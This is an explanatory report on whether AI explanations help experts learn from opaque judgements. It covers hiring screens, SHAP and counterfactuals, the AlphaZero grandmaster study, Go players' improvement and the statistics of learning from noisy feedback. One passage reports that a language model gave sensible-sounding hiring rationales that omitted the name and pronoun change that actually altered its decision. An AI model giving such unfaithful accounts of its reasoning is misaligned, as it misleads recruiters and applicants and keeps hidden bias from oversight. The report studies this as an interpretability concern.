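# Can AI explanations of opaque judgements help experts in hiring, strategy and investment?

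## What is an AI explanation, and which judgements are opaque?

An AI explanation is anything that conveys to a person why an artificial intelligence system reached its output. People need such explanations because modern systems learn from large numbers of examples, and nobody writes down the rules they end up following. Like experienced people, these systems can make good judgements whose grounds nobody can fully state, which this report calls opaque judgements. Chess and Go players have turned some opaque machine judgements into lessons. It is less clear whether the same can work in hiring, business strategy and investment, because these are messy domains, where the data are noisy, outcomes arrive late or never, and people disagree about what success is.

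In this invented example, a woman with a degree in electrical engineering and twenty years' experience running networks for the armed forces applies for a mid-level IT job. The employer has 200 applications and room for 20 interviews, and its screening model gives her 31 points out of 100, well below the cutoff. The recruiter liked her résumé and asks why she scored so low. Her résumé is based on one that Karvonen and Marks (2025) used to test language models in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*.

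### From résumé to score

A trained model is a long calculation. To score a résumé, the software turns it into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. It passes the results to another layer, which does the same with its own weights, and after many layers it produces a score. The weights come from training, in which developers run the model on past examples, measure how far each output is from the recorded answer, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat.

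That procedure doesn't require any weight to correspond to something a recruiter would recognise. The same weights help score every applicant, and the effect of one trait, such as military service, may be spread across many weights. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the strategies of the company's Claude models lie in billions of computations for every word and "arrive inscrutable to us". A developer could print out every weight and every intermediate result. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) accept that such a printout would be a true account of the decision, but add that nobody could understand it for all but trivial problems.

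A model can be opaque because it is complex or because it is secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for one that a company keeps secret. A recruiter using a vendor's screening tool may face either kind. Disclosing the model would end the secrecy, but a model too complicated to comprehend would still be opaque.

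Opacity does not always matter. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program built by DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game decided by its 37th move, which experts had not expected and could not explain at the time. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, remark that the program's opacity did no harm in this case. The result of the game showed that the move was good. When an employer rejects a job applicant, no comparable result shows whether the decision was right.

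### The forms an explanation can take

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of methods, sorts explanations into feature scores, counterfactuals, rules, examples and concepts. Language models add reasons in ordinary prose. For the applicant with 31 points, the recruiter might see any of these:

| Form | What appears on the recruiter's screen |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Average applicant 50; only military employers −11.5; no cloud software −7.5; total 31 |
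| Similar past cases | Of the five earlier applicants most like her, one got an interview |
| If-then rule | If no private-sector job in ten years and no cloud software, then no interview |
| Counterfactual | With one cloud certificate she would have made the shortlist |
| Concept inside the network | An internal pattern that tracks "dated skills" was active and lowered the score |
| Written rationale | "Solid experience, but mostly in government, and no sign of current tools" |

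Feature attribution gives each input a score for its share in the output. The best-known method, SHAP, borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose that the average applicant scores 50. Feed in only the fact that all her employers were military, and the score falls to 40. Feed in only the missing cloud software, and it falls to 44. With both facts it is 31. The military history therefore costs 10 points if it enters first and 13 if it enters second, which averages to 11.5; the missing software costs 6 or 9, which averages to 7.5. The two shares add up to the 19 points that separate her from the average. For a full set of features $F$ the share of feature $j$ is

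$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the features in $S$ are known. The sum is the same averaging over orders of entry, for any number of features.

Attribution methods measure different things. Samek and his co-authors compare SHAP-like decomposition, which divides a case's score among its inputs, with sensitivity analysis, which finds the inputs whose change would move the score most. In their example of a photograph that a network correctly labels "rooster", sensitivity analysis highlights some yellow flowers in front of the bird because removing them would raise the score, even though flowers are not evidence of a rooster. Attribution methods also tend not to show how the model used an input. Rudin shows two heatmaps of the same picture of a dog, one explaining the label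 "Siberian husky" and the other explaining the label "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

Past cases and rules are closer to how recruiters already talk. Software can pick cases that resemble the applicant, or training examples that strongly influenced her score. A rule gives a threshold that the recruiter can apply to the next résumé. A counterfactual gives the smallest change that would have reversed the output. Rudin points out that what counts as small depends on the person. A certificate that one applicant could earn in a weekend might take another a year.

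Concept methods examine the network's internal activity. Karvonen and Marks ran models on texts that signalled different races or genders, averaged the internal activity for each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the network's internal space. They then shifted the internal activity for every applicant to the midpoint along that direction. In the four open models they altered, gaps in interview rates of up to 11 percentage points shrank to below 2.5, which is good evidence that the direction had affected the decisions. Researchers used related methods to extract chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program.

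In a written rationale, a language model gives the reasons for its own recommendation in ordinary language. This is the easiest form of explanation to read. For the résumé behind the invented applicant, Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, recommended against an interview for reasons a recruiter might well have given: a dated format, a mostly military career and no experience at modern technology companies. But the same model accepted the same résumé under a different name and pronoun, and its reasons sounded just as sensible. A plausible rationale can therefore omit the factor that changed the decision.

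### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Most of these forms can be added to a model that stays opaque. The alternative is a model that a person can read directly. Rudin compares COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest, with a much simpler model. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. The whole of the simpler model is three if-then rules, so it needs no further explanation. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The two models have similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

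*JobMatchAI* (2026) describes a similar system for recruitment. It scores the match between a candidate and a job as a weighted sum of six factors, including skill, experience, location and salary. Users can adjust the weights with sliders and watch the ranking change. A language model then turns the six scores into a paragraph. Because it receives the scores and supporting evidence but not the résumé, it cannot inflate a candidate's rank, though it could still describe the scores badly. MIT researchers who built a comparable system to explain SHAP values in prose found that it made more errors as they added more style instructions, according to MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*. One of JobMatchAI's six factors, the similarity in meaning between the résumé and the job text, is calculated from embeddings, which are learned numerical summaries of text and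 are themselves opaque.

An explanation added after a model produces its output may not be faithful, meaning that it may not report what actually drove the output. The job recommender in *Developing an Intelligent Job Recommendation System Using Semantic Retrieval* (2026) lists shared keywords and matching filters beside each posting, but its designers concede that these do not fully interpret the embeddings the system also uses. Rudin argues that an added explanation can never be perfectly faithful, because it would then equal the model and make the model unnecessary. Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs may be unfaithful. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal record correlate with race, so the simple model could have predicted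 the scores without using the same inputs as COMPAS.

Rudin comes close to recommending readable models everywhere, or at least for all high-stakes decisions, and holds that they usually lose little accuracy where the data come in meaningful columns such as age or number of arrests. Dan Philps, a quantitative investor, makes the same case for stock picking in CFA Institute's *Machine Learning* (2021), an opinion piece. He reports that his team's learned rules do almost as well as its black boxes, though he is describing his own product. The larger difficulty with using readable models everywhere is that résumés, business plans and earnings calls are mostly free text. Somebody has to turn them into columns before a short list of rules can apply, and much of the judgement may lie in that step.

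### What counts as a right answer

Showing that the model misjudged the applicant requires a ground truth, the correct answer against which to score a judgement. Here, the ground truth is how well she would have done the job. Employers rarely have it, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a supervisor's rating after a year. A model trained on ratings learns to predict those ratings, including anything in them that reflects the supervisor rather than the work.

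The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in the whole group. It limits how accurate even a good model's recommendations can be. Suppose that 20 of the 200 applicants would do well, and that the model picks 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. It then recommends 16 good applicants and 36 others, so fewer than a third of its recommendations are right, even if the reasons it gives are convincing.

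### Three jobs for a reason

A recruiter who asks an AI to explain a recommendation may want to decide whether to accept it, may want to learn something for judging later applicants, or may need to justify the decision to their manager, the applicant or a court. Sheh and Monteath observe that research has largely neglected the second purpose, teaching. The evidence suggests that an explanation can serve one of these purposes well and fail at another.

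On single recommendations the danger is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. The hope is for complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes this precise by measuring three errors against the ground truth: $L_H$ for the human, $L_{AI}$ for the machine and $L_{HAI}$ for the team. The team is complementary when

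$$L_{HAI}<\min(L_H,\,L_{AI})$$

It is much harder for a person working with an AI to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone than to outperform only the person. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, finds that the combination beats people alone by about half a standard deviation on average, but falls short of the better partner by about a third of a standard deviation. Without a ground truth, nobody can compute the error of the person, the AI or the combination.

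Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation helps with a single decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and highlights the path, anyone can trace it. A list of influential features doesn't let people verify the answer in this way. The recruiter can confirm that the résumé mentions no cloud software. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, calls for this kind of test against source evidence instead of relying on plausibility. But the recruiter still can't confirm from it that the candidate would do the job badly.

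Fok and Weld call faithfulness largely irrelevant to decision performance, which seems to directly contradict Rudin, but they are mostly discussing different uses of explanations. An engineer needs a faithful explanation to find a fault in a model. For example, Samek and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma and heart problems as low-risk because such patients had received closer care. Knowing how a sound model works is much less help in judging whether it is right about a particular person.

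Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, showed 3,800 lay participants the same predictions of apartment prices and varied only how much of the model they could see. People who saw a simple formula with two inputs were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow it more closely when doing so would have helped. In the main set-up, people who saw the model's workings were less likely than others to correct its large errors on unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. A note pointing out the oddity nearly eliminated this difference, so the likely cause is too much information at once.

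Similarly, AI advice can improve people's decisions without teaching them. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of some nutrient. Participants who got a recommendation with an explanation chose better at the time, but on later questions about the same nutritional fact they showed no more learning than people who had received no help. Making them commit to an answer first did not change this. When the researchers showed only the explanation, without the recommendation, participants both chose better and learned, and this result held in a replication with 300 people. The simulated AI was always right, and the lessons were single facts about food, which is very different from learning to judge applicants. Still, professionals showed a similar pattern in an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, summarised in *Verification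 Learning Theory* (2026). Management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4, but afterwards they knew no more than colleagues who had used ordinary online resources.

An explanation meant to justify a decision has to satisfy an audience, such as a regulator. European law gives people rights to information about automated decisions, through the General Data Protection Regulation and more recently the AI Act. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked legal experts whether explanations of a credit-scoring system would meet such requirements. Rudin notes that the data protection rules leave it unclear whether an explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful. An unfaithful explanation might therefore satisfy a regulator. A faithful one may also fail to satisfy its audience. Philps shows a SHAP chart for a stock-picking model, calls it "an explanation that needs its own explanation",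 and doubts that a portfolio manager would dare to take it to a compliance officer after a trading error.

### Two opaque judges

A reader of Philps's article objected that people can explain their decisions but nobody can verify that their explanations are accurate, and asked whether he held AI to a higher standard than humans. The objection is fair. Sheh and Monteath also concede that much human decision-making does not come from conscious thought, so the reasons people give are often reconstructions. *Let's Get You Hired* (2025) notes that job applicants rarely receive an adequate explanation, whether a recruiter or software rejected them.

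A recruiter who overrules the screening model replaces one opaque judgement with another. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a comparison of GPT-4 with recruiters on real résumés that found limited agreement, but disagreement alone cannot show which of them was wrong. The model is easier to test, because researchers can give it the same résumé twice, changing only the name and pronoun, and compare the answers, as Karvonen and Marks did. A recruiter cannot reread a résumé as if for the first time, so researchers who test employers for discrimination have to send matched résumés to many of them and compare averages.

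## Why could chess grandmasters learn from AlphaZero?

A chess player who doubts a move can return to the same position, try the alternative and see what happens, which a recruiter cannot do with an applicant. This is one reason the clearest case of experts learning from an opaque machine judgement comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the program for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title.

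AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search uses the network to explore possible continuations before the program moves. People can read a record of the lines the search examined, but the network's calculations are as opaque as those of the screening model that scores a résumé.

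### Human concepts inside the network

Teaching is easier if teacher and pupil share some concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network had formed concepts that chess players would recognise. They took positions from 100,000 human games and computed the value of known concepts in each position, such as whether a player is in check or how freely the pieces can move. Some of these concepts came from Stockfish, an engine whose programmers wrote human chess knowledge into its evaluation formula. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves.

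For each concept they then fitted a probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept from the network's internal activity. If $z$ is the list of activity values at one layer, the probe for a numerical concept is

$$g(z)=w\cdot z+b$$

The researchers chose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to fit up to 100,000 positions, left AlphaZero unchanged, and tested the probe on 30,000 other positions. If the probe predicts a concept well, the layer holds that concept in an easily readable form. For comparison, they also fitted probes to the raw board and to an untrained network, and these predicted many concepts poorly.

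The team could read many human concepts from the trained network with high but not perfect accuracy. Most emerged after about 32,000 of the million training steps. When the team predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from piece counts alone, the implied piece values settled close to those that beginners learn. The network learned about material first, then subtler matters such as king safety and mobility. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, had not yet seen the other results when he compared games between successive versions of the program and found much the same order.

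Other programs show a similar overlap. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) reports comparable probe results for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built in the same style. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the Go program AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner openings that human players study, from beginner to advanced, and then found strategies outside traditional Go knowledge.

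A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. McGrath and his colleagues accept this, and they could not explain most of what they found in the later layers. As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to read out from its network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drift away from human concepts in a different kind of network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50 to 65 per cent. If a chess program has ideas that people lack, the later layers are a sensible place to look for them.

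### Extracting ideas that human games lack

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in the network's internal space. Karvonen and Marks found their directions for race and gender by comparing texts that they had labelled themselves. Nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so the chess researchers used AlphaZero's search instead. For any position, the search record contains the line the program settled on and inferior lines it passed over. The researchers looked for a direction along which the network's activity was higher at every step of the chosen line:

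$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T$$

Here $v$ is the concept vector, $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity $t$ moves into the chosen line, and $z_t^{-}$ is its activity at the same point of an inferior line. The quantity $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$. Making it small pushes most entries to zero, so the concept depends on few parts of the network. A working version also needs a margin, because a zero vector satisfies the inequality as written. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

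Suppose the activity consisted of three numbers, (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 1, 3) in the inferior one. The vector (0, 1, 0) gives 5 for the chosen line and 1 for the other, so it separates them with a single entry. Each of the two layers the researchers searched has 16,384 numbers, and every vector had to satisfy many inequalities, including some for inferior lines that branched off a few moves later. Where a good plan works by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

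They applied this method to positions from AlphaZero's own games where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, so it would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the other. Ideas that separate two such strong versions must have appeared late in training, so they are unlikely to be elementary.

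The search produced many vectors, some of which described known ideas or fitted only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether they could teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved significantly less. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

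The next filter removed concepts that human games already contain. The researchers ran grandmaster games and AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted from each set the main directions in which its activity varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the leading $k$ directions of each set:

$$\text{novelty}_k=\min_{\beta}\Bigl\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Bigr\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Bigl\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Bigr\rVert^2$$

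The $u_i$ are the directions, and $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the weights that give the closest reconstruction. A positive score means that the concept can be reconstructed more closely from AlphaZero's games than from human games. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teaching test and 17 or 18 passed both tests.

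This test of novelty is narrower than it may sound. It compares games, so it may miss ideas that players know but seldom dare to play. It also relies on AlphaZero's network to represent the human games, and a grandmaster may represent them differently.

For each surviving concept, the researchers picked example positions in which AlphaZero's chosen line scored higher along the vector than an inferior line at every step. In one of them, White has a queen and rooks massed near a weakened king. AlphaZero retreats the queen to begin a slow regrouping on the other side of the board, whereas most players would capture a pawn and press the attack. The researchers report that only AlphaZero's plan keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

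### Testing the grandmasters

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. This came to 36 to 48 puzzles per player, counting the repeated ones twice. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last stages.

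| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. (The article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16.) Of the 13 concepts tested, players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

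The article reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and calls it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. If the true standard error is close to that minimum, the gain is still more than twice as large, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12. Schut and her co-authors call the result a proof of concept and ask for a larger study.

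The human study had no control group. No grandmaster took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between, and none studied lines from unrelated positions. Only the AI pupil was tested against a comparison with random positions. The grandmasters' improvement could therefore have come from easier puzzles in the closing test, since random assignment only roughly balances difficulty when each concept has so few puzzles. Priming could also explain it, because players who have just seen a dozen solutions full of quiet, odd-looking moves might simply learn to distrust the natural move. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for hidden ideas every day. That is plausible, but a group that studied equally surprising lines from other concepts would have settled the question.

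*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, suggests that the grandmasters may often have known the idea behind a move but missed it because they could not calculate as far as AlphaZero. This could well explain many of the failures in the first test. It explains the later improvement less well, because a few worked solutions are unlikely to make a world champion calculate better, though they might persuade one to calculate moves that he or she would usually dismiss. The post also names the players as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's play as a co-author of the earlier paper, but the published article does not identify his scores.

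An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, though the preprint adds that the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. Scoring against one program can mark a good answer wrong. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points, two of the resulting networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave about the same probability to the other reply. If a player had been tested on that position, either reply would have been marked wrong against two of the four networks. The preprint describes checks on the puzzles, including self-play, that should make such cases rarer, but it also includes a drawn position in which a grandmaster disputed AlphaZero's move.

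### A lesson without stated reasons

The grandmasters saw positions and sequences of moves, without labels, concept vectors or written rationales, and worked out for themselves what the positions had in common. This resembles ordinary chess coaching, in which students solve sets of puzzles on a theme, except that the method produces no description of the theme. The researchers offer their own descriptions of the concepts only tentatively.

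The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero because of what they already knew about chess. Schut and her co-authors found that the new concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against human principles. They linked one new concept, for instance, to the known concepts of space and recapture. One player called a move in AlphaZero's line useful but "not natural". A novice shown the same dozen positions would probably have seen only strange moves. The researchers chose top players because they suspected that nobody else could learn from so few examples.

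*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, notes that newer models can justify their moves in English and suggests that this could speed up human learning. The grandmasters received no written justifications, so their improvement doesn't test that idea. Their improvement does suggest that strong players can learn from examples alone, even though a sequence of moves, like a written justification, can mislead people about the real reasons for a network's moves.

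### What Go professionals learned

Professional Go players have learned from machines on a much larger scale, without researchers having to extract concepts for them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Scientific American reported that the quality of play stayed fairly level for 66 years, then began to climb after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also tried new moves more often and earlier in the game. These moves had on average been worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but afterwards they were associated with better play.

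The study has no comparison group of professionals who lacked access to AI, but such a break after 66 flat years is hard to attribute to anything else. It is less clear how much the players understood. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analysed 749,190 professional moves made around the time a Go program was publicly released. Players improved most early in the game, and their moves came closer to the program's suggestions. Choi and colleagues point out that uncertainty is highest at this stage, so good advice is most useful then. Players can also memorise a program's moves most easily early on, because the same positions recur. The gains were smaller later, when every game is different and a player has to apply a general idea.

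*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examined 1.3 million moves by professional Go players and found that they began learning from AI only after they could observe the programs' reasoning. AlphaGo's public games showed only its moves. Open-source programs later let players see which moves a program was considering and how it rated each one. In an essay on the study, Henrik Karlsson dates the start of this learning to about 18 months after AlphaGo's breakthrough, when the open-source program Leela Zero appeared.

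Shin, Kim and Kim take this as evidence that explainability matters for human learning. The timing supports their view, but several things changed together. Professionals with Leela Zero could see the program's analysis, and could also use it to examine any position, including mistakes from their own recent games. Players had also had 18 months to absorb AlphaGo's published games. The data don't show how much each of these changes contributed. The program's "reasoning" also consisted of candidate moves, likely continuations and estimated chances of winning rather than reasons in words, which is close to what the grandmasters saw in the AlphaZero study.

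### What made the lessons checkable

Another puzzle from the AlphaZero study shows why players could test what they learned. The grandmaster, playing White, put a bishop on the square e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and then retreated it to e3. Both routes lead to the same position except for that pawn.

A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White stands better. With the pawn still on h7, the same sacrifice loses. Five features of chess allow a player to confirm this:

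| Condition | At work in this position |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Black has a limited set of legal replies to the bishop move, and it is the same for every player on every day |
| An agreed result | "White stands better" is a claim about White's chances of winning or drawing, and nobody disputes what counts as a win |
| Unlimited replay | A player can set up the board once with the pawn on h6 and once with it on h7, and play on from both |
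| A judge stronger than any person | A player who still believes in the direct move to e3 can test it against an engine that no human can beat |
| Immediate feedback | The engine rates both versions within seconds, while the player still remembers why he or she chose the move |

The researchers inferred from AlphaZero's moves, without any explanation from the network, that the pawn on h6 makes the sacrifice work. The Lichess writer reached the same conclusion by comparing the two versions of the position. The claim can be right even if the network found the bishop move in some other way. A chess student therefore doesn't need a faithful account of the network's calculations, because they can check the lesson directly on the board.

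The history of Go gives some indication of which conditions mattered most. In 2016 professionals already had fixed rules, an agreed result and public proof that AlphaGo was stronger than they were, and they could replay its games freely. But they didn't have a strong program of their own with which to check their own moves immediately. Their measured improvement began at about the time they got one.

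## Why are reasons harder to check in hiring, strategy and investment?

Recruiters have no engine that can check within seconds whether rejecting an applicant was a mistake. They learn mostly by choosing people and seeing how they turn out, and managers and investors learn in much the same way. Some professionals become very good judges through this experience, but others gain only confidence. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman tried to work out what makes the difference. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition works, such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had mostly studied intuitions that fail.

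### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must offer regular cues, observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the person must have had a proper chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition is met. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do. He continued to feel certain even after results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

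Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and compiled a list of the cues they had used. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and wrote a training programme for newcomers. Chess researchers later did something similar with AlphaZero, turning its opaque judgements into lessons.

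Kahneman and Klein expect less from a similar study of stock traders. They argue that if public information could predict how a particular share will do, the price would already reflect it, so they treat the future value of single stocks as close to unpredictable. On company strategy, they suspect that many celebrated decisions made on gut feeling owed more to luck than to genius. They cite Philip Tetlock's long study of forecasts, in which experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. For hiring, they cite a review by James Shanteau that lists personnel selectors and stockbrokers among the experienced professionals who perform poorly, and livestock judges and chess masters among those who do well. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise of this kind exists but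 emerges only under certain conditions.

Machines can do better than people when cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein report a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared expert judgement with a formula. The formula was more accurate in 63 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. The formula had a large lead on some outcomes, including job turnover. They attribute its advantage largely to consistency, since a formula gives a weak cue the same weight every time and people don't. This makes it harder to learn from the machine, because its advantage comes partly from the weak cues that people can least easily confirm for themselves.

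### Kind and wicked environments

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting where people learn something with the setting where they use it. Its example is a personnel manager who has seen how past applicants' test scores related to their performance and now uses the test on new applicants. The environment is kind if the two settings match and the feedback is accurate and plentiful. It can be kind even if the test predicts performance only roughly, as long as the errors are random. The environment is wicked if the feedback is missing or misleading, or if the new applicants differ systematically from the old ones.

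Hiring, strategy and investment suffer from both random and systematic error. Random errors average out with enough cases, but a larger sample may not reduce systematic error and can make a manager more certain of something false.

### Chance in outcomes

A good decision can turn out badly. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) asked about 600 people to run an imaginary bread shop and decide how many loaves to order each day. Most of them received advice from an algorithm that soon came close to the best possible order. Daily demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves for some participants and between 50 and 950 for others, so in the second group even the best order often left the shop with empty shelves or stale bread. Following the algorithm every time would have raised profits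 by about 3 per cent with steady demand and 27 per cent with erratic demand. People facing erratic demand had more to gain from the advice and followed it more often, but by the end they trusted it less, rating it 3.8 out of 7 against 4.8 in the steady group.

Given enough cases, statistics can separate a useful cue from luck. Correlation measures how closely two things move together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose a résumé feature has a correlation of 0.2 with job performance. If both follow a bell curve, about 56 per cent of people who are above average on the feature will also be above average at the job, compared with 50 per cent for a feature unrelated to performance. Few recruiters would notice that difference from memory.

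To test the cue, an employer has to choose how often to be wrong. Testing at the two-sided 5 per cent level means that a worthless cue will look useful, in one direction or the other, one time in twenty. A power of 80 per cent means that the test will detect a real cue of the stated strength four times in five. The number of hires needed is roughly

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{arctanh} r}\right)^2+3$$

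where $r$ is the true correlation, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For small correlations $\operatorname{arctanh} r$ is almost the same as $r$, so halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number. A correlation of 0.2 takes about 194 hires to detect, and a correlation of 0.1 takes about 783.

An employer who hires 20 people a year would need almost ten years for the first cue and 39 for the second. A test of the first cue after one year would detect it only about 13 per cent of the time. With 20 hires, the cue would pass the test only if it showed a correlation of at least 0.44 in the records, so a cue that passed would look more than twice as strong as it is. Even specialists underestimate this problem. In a 1971 study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, experienced methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, chose poor sample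 sizes when they relied on intuition.

Investors can do a similar calculation with the information ratio, which is the average amount by which a rule beats its benchmark in a year, divided by how much that amount varies from year to year. A rule that beats the market by 2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, has an information ratio of 0.5. The t-statistic compares the average gain with the uncertainty in that average, and investors conventionally want it to be about 2. Its expected value after $T$ years is

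$$E[t]=\text{information ratio}\times\sqrt{T}$$

so the rule needs 16 years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. Even then luck would leave it below the usual threshold almost half the time. For 80 per cent power it needs $(1.96+0.84)^2/0.5^2$, or about 31 years. An investor who adopted the rule at 30 would be over 60 before having a good chance of confirming that it worked. In any single year, this perfectly sound rule would have a 31 per cent chance of trailing its benchmark.

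These figures assume a test of one reason, chosen in advance. A language model can supply a hundred plausible reasons in a few minutes. If all of them were worthless and each was tested at the 5 per cent level, about five would appear to succeed by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such false success would be more than 99 per cent. Testing each reason at the 0.05 per cent level guards against this, but raises the number of hires needed to detect a correlation of 0.2 from 194 to about 458.

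### Results that come too late

*Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) notes that job applicants' true qualities often become visible only in the long term. In strategy, decision-makers may leave before they learn the result. Suppose a company buys another business every two years and needs five years to tell whether each purchase paid off. A director who serves for ten years takes part in five purchases and learns the results of two or three. By the time a result is known, competitors and interest rates have changed, and the directors may no longer agree on why they voted for the deal.

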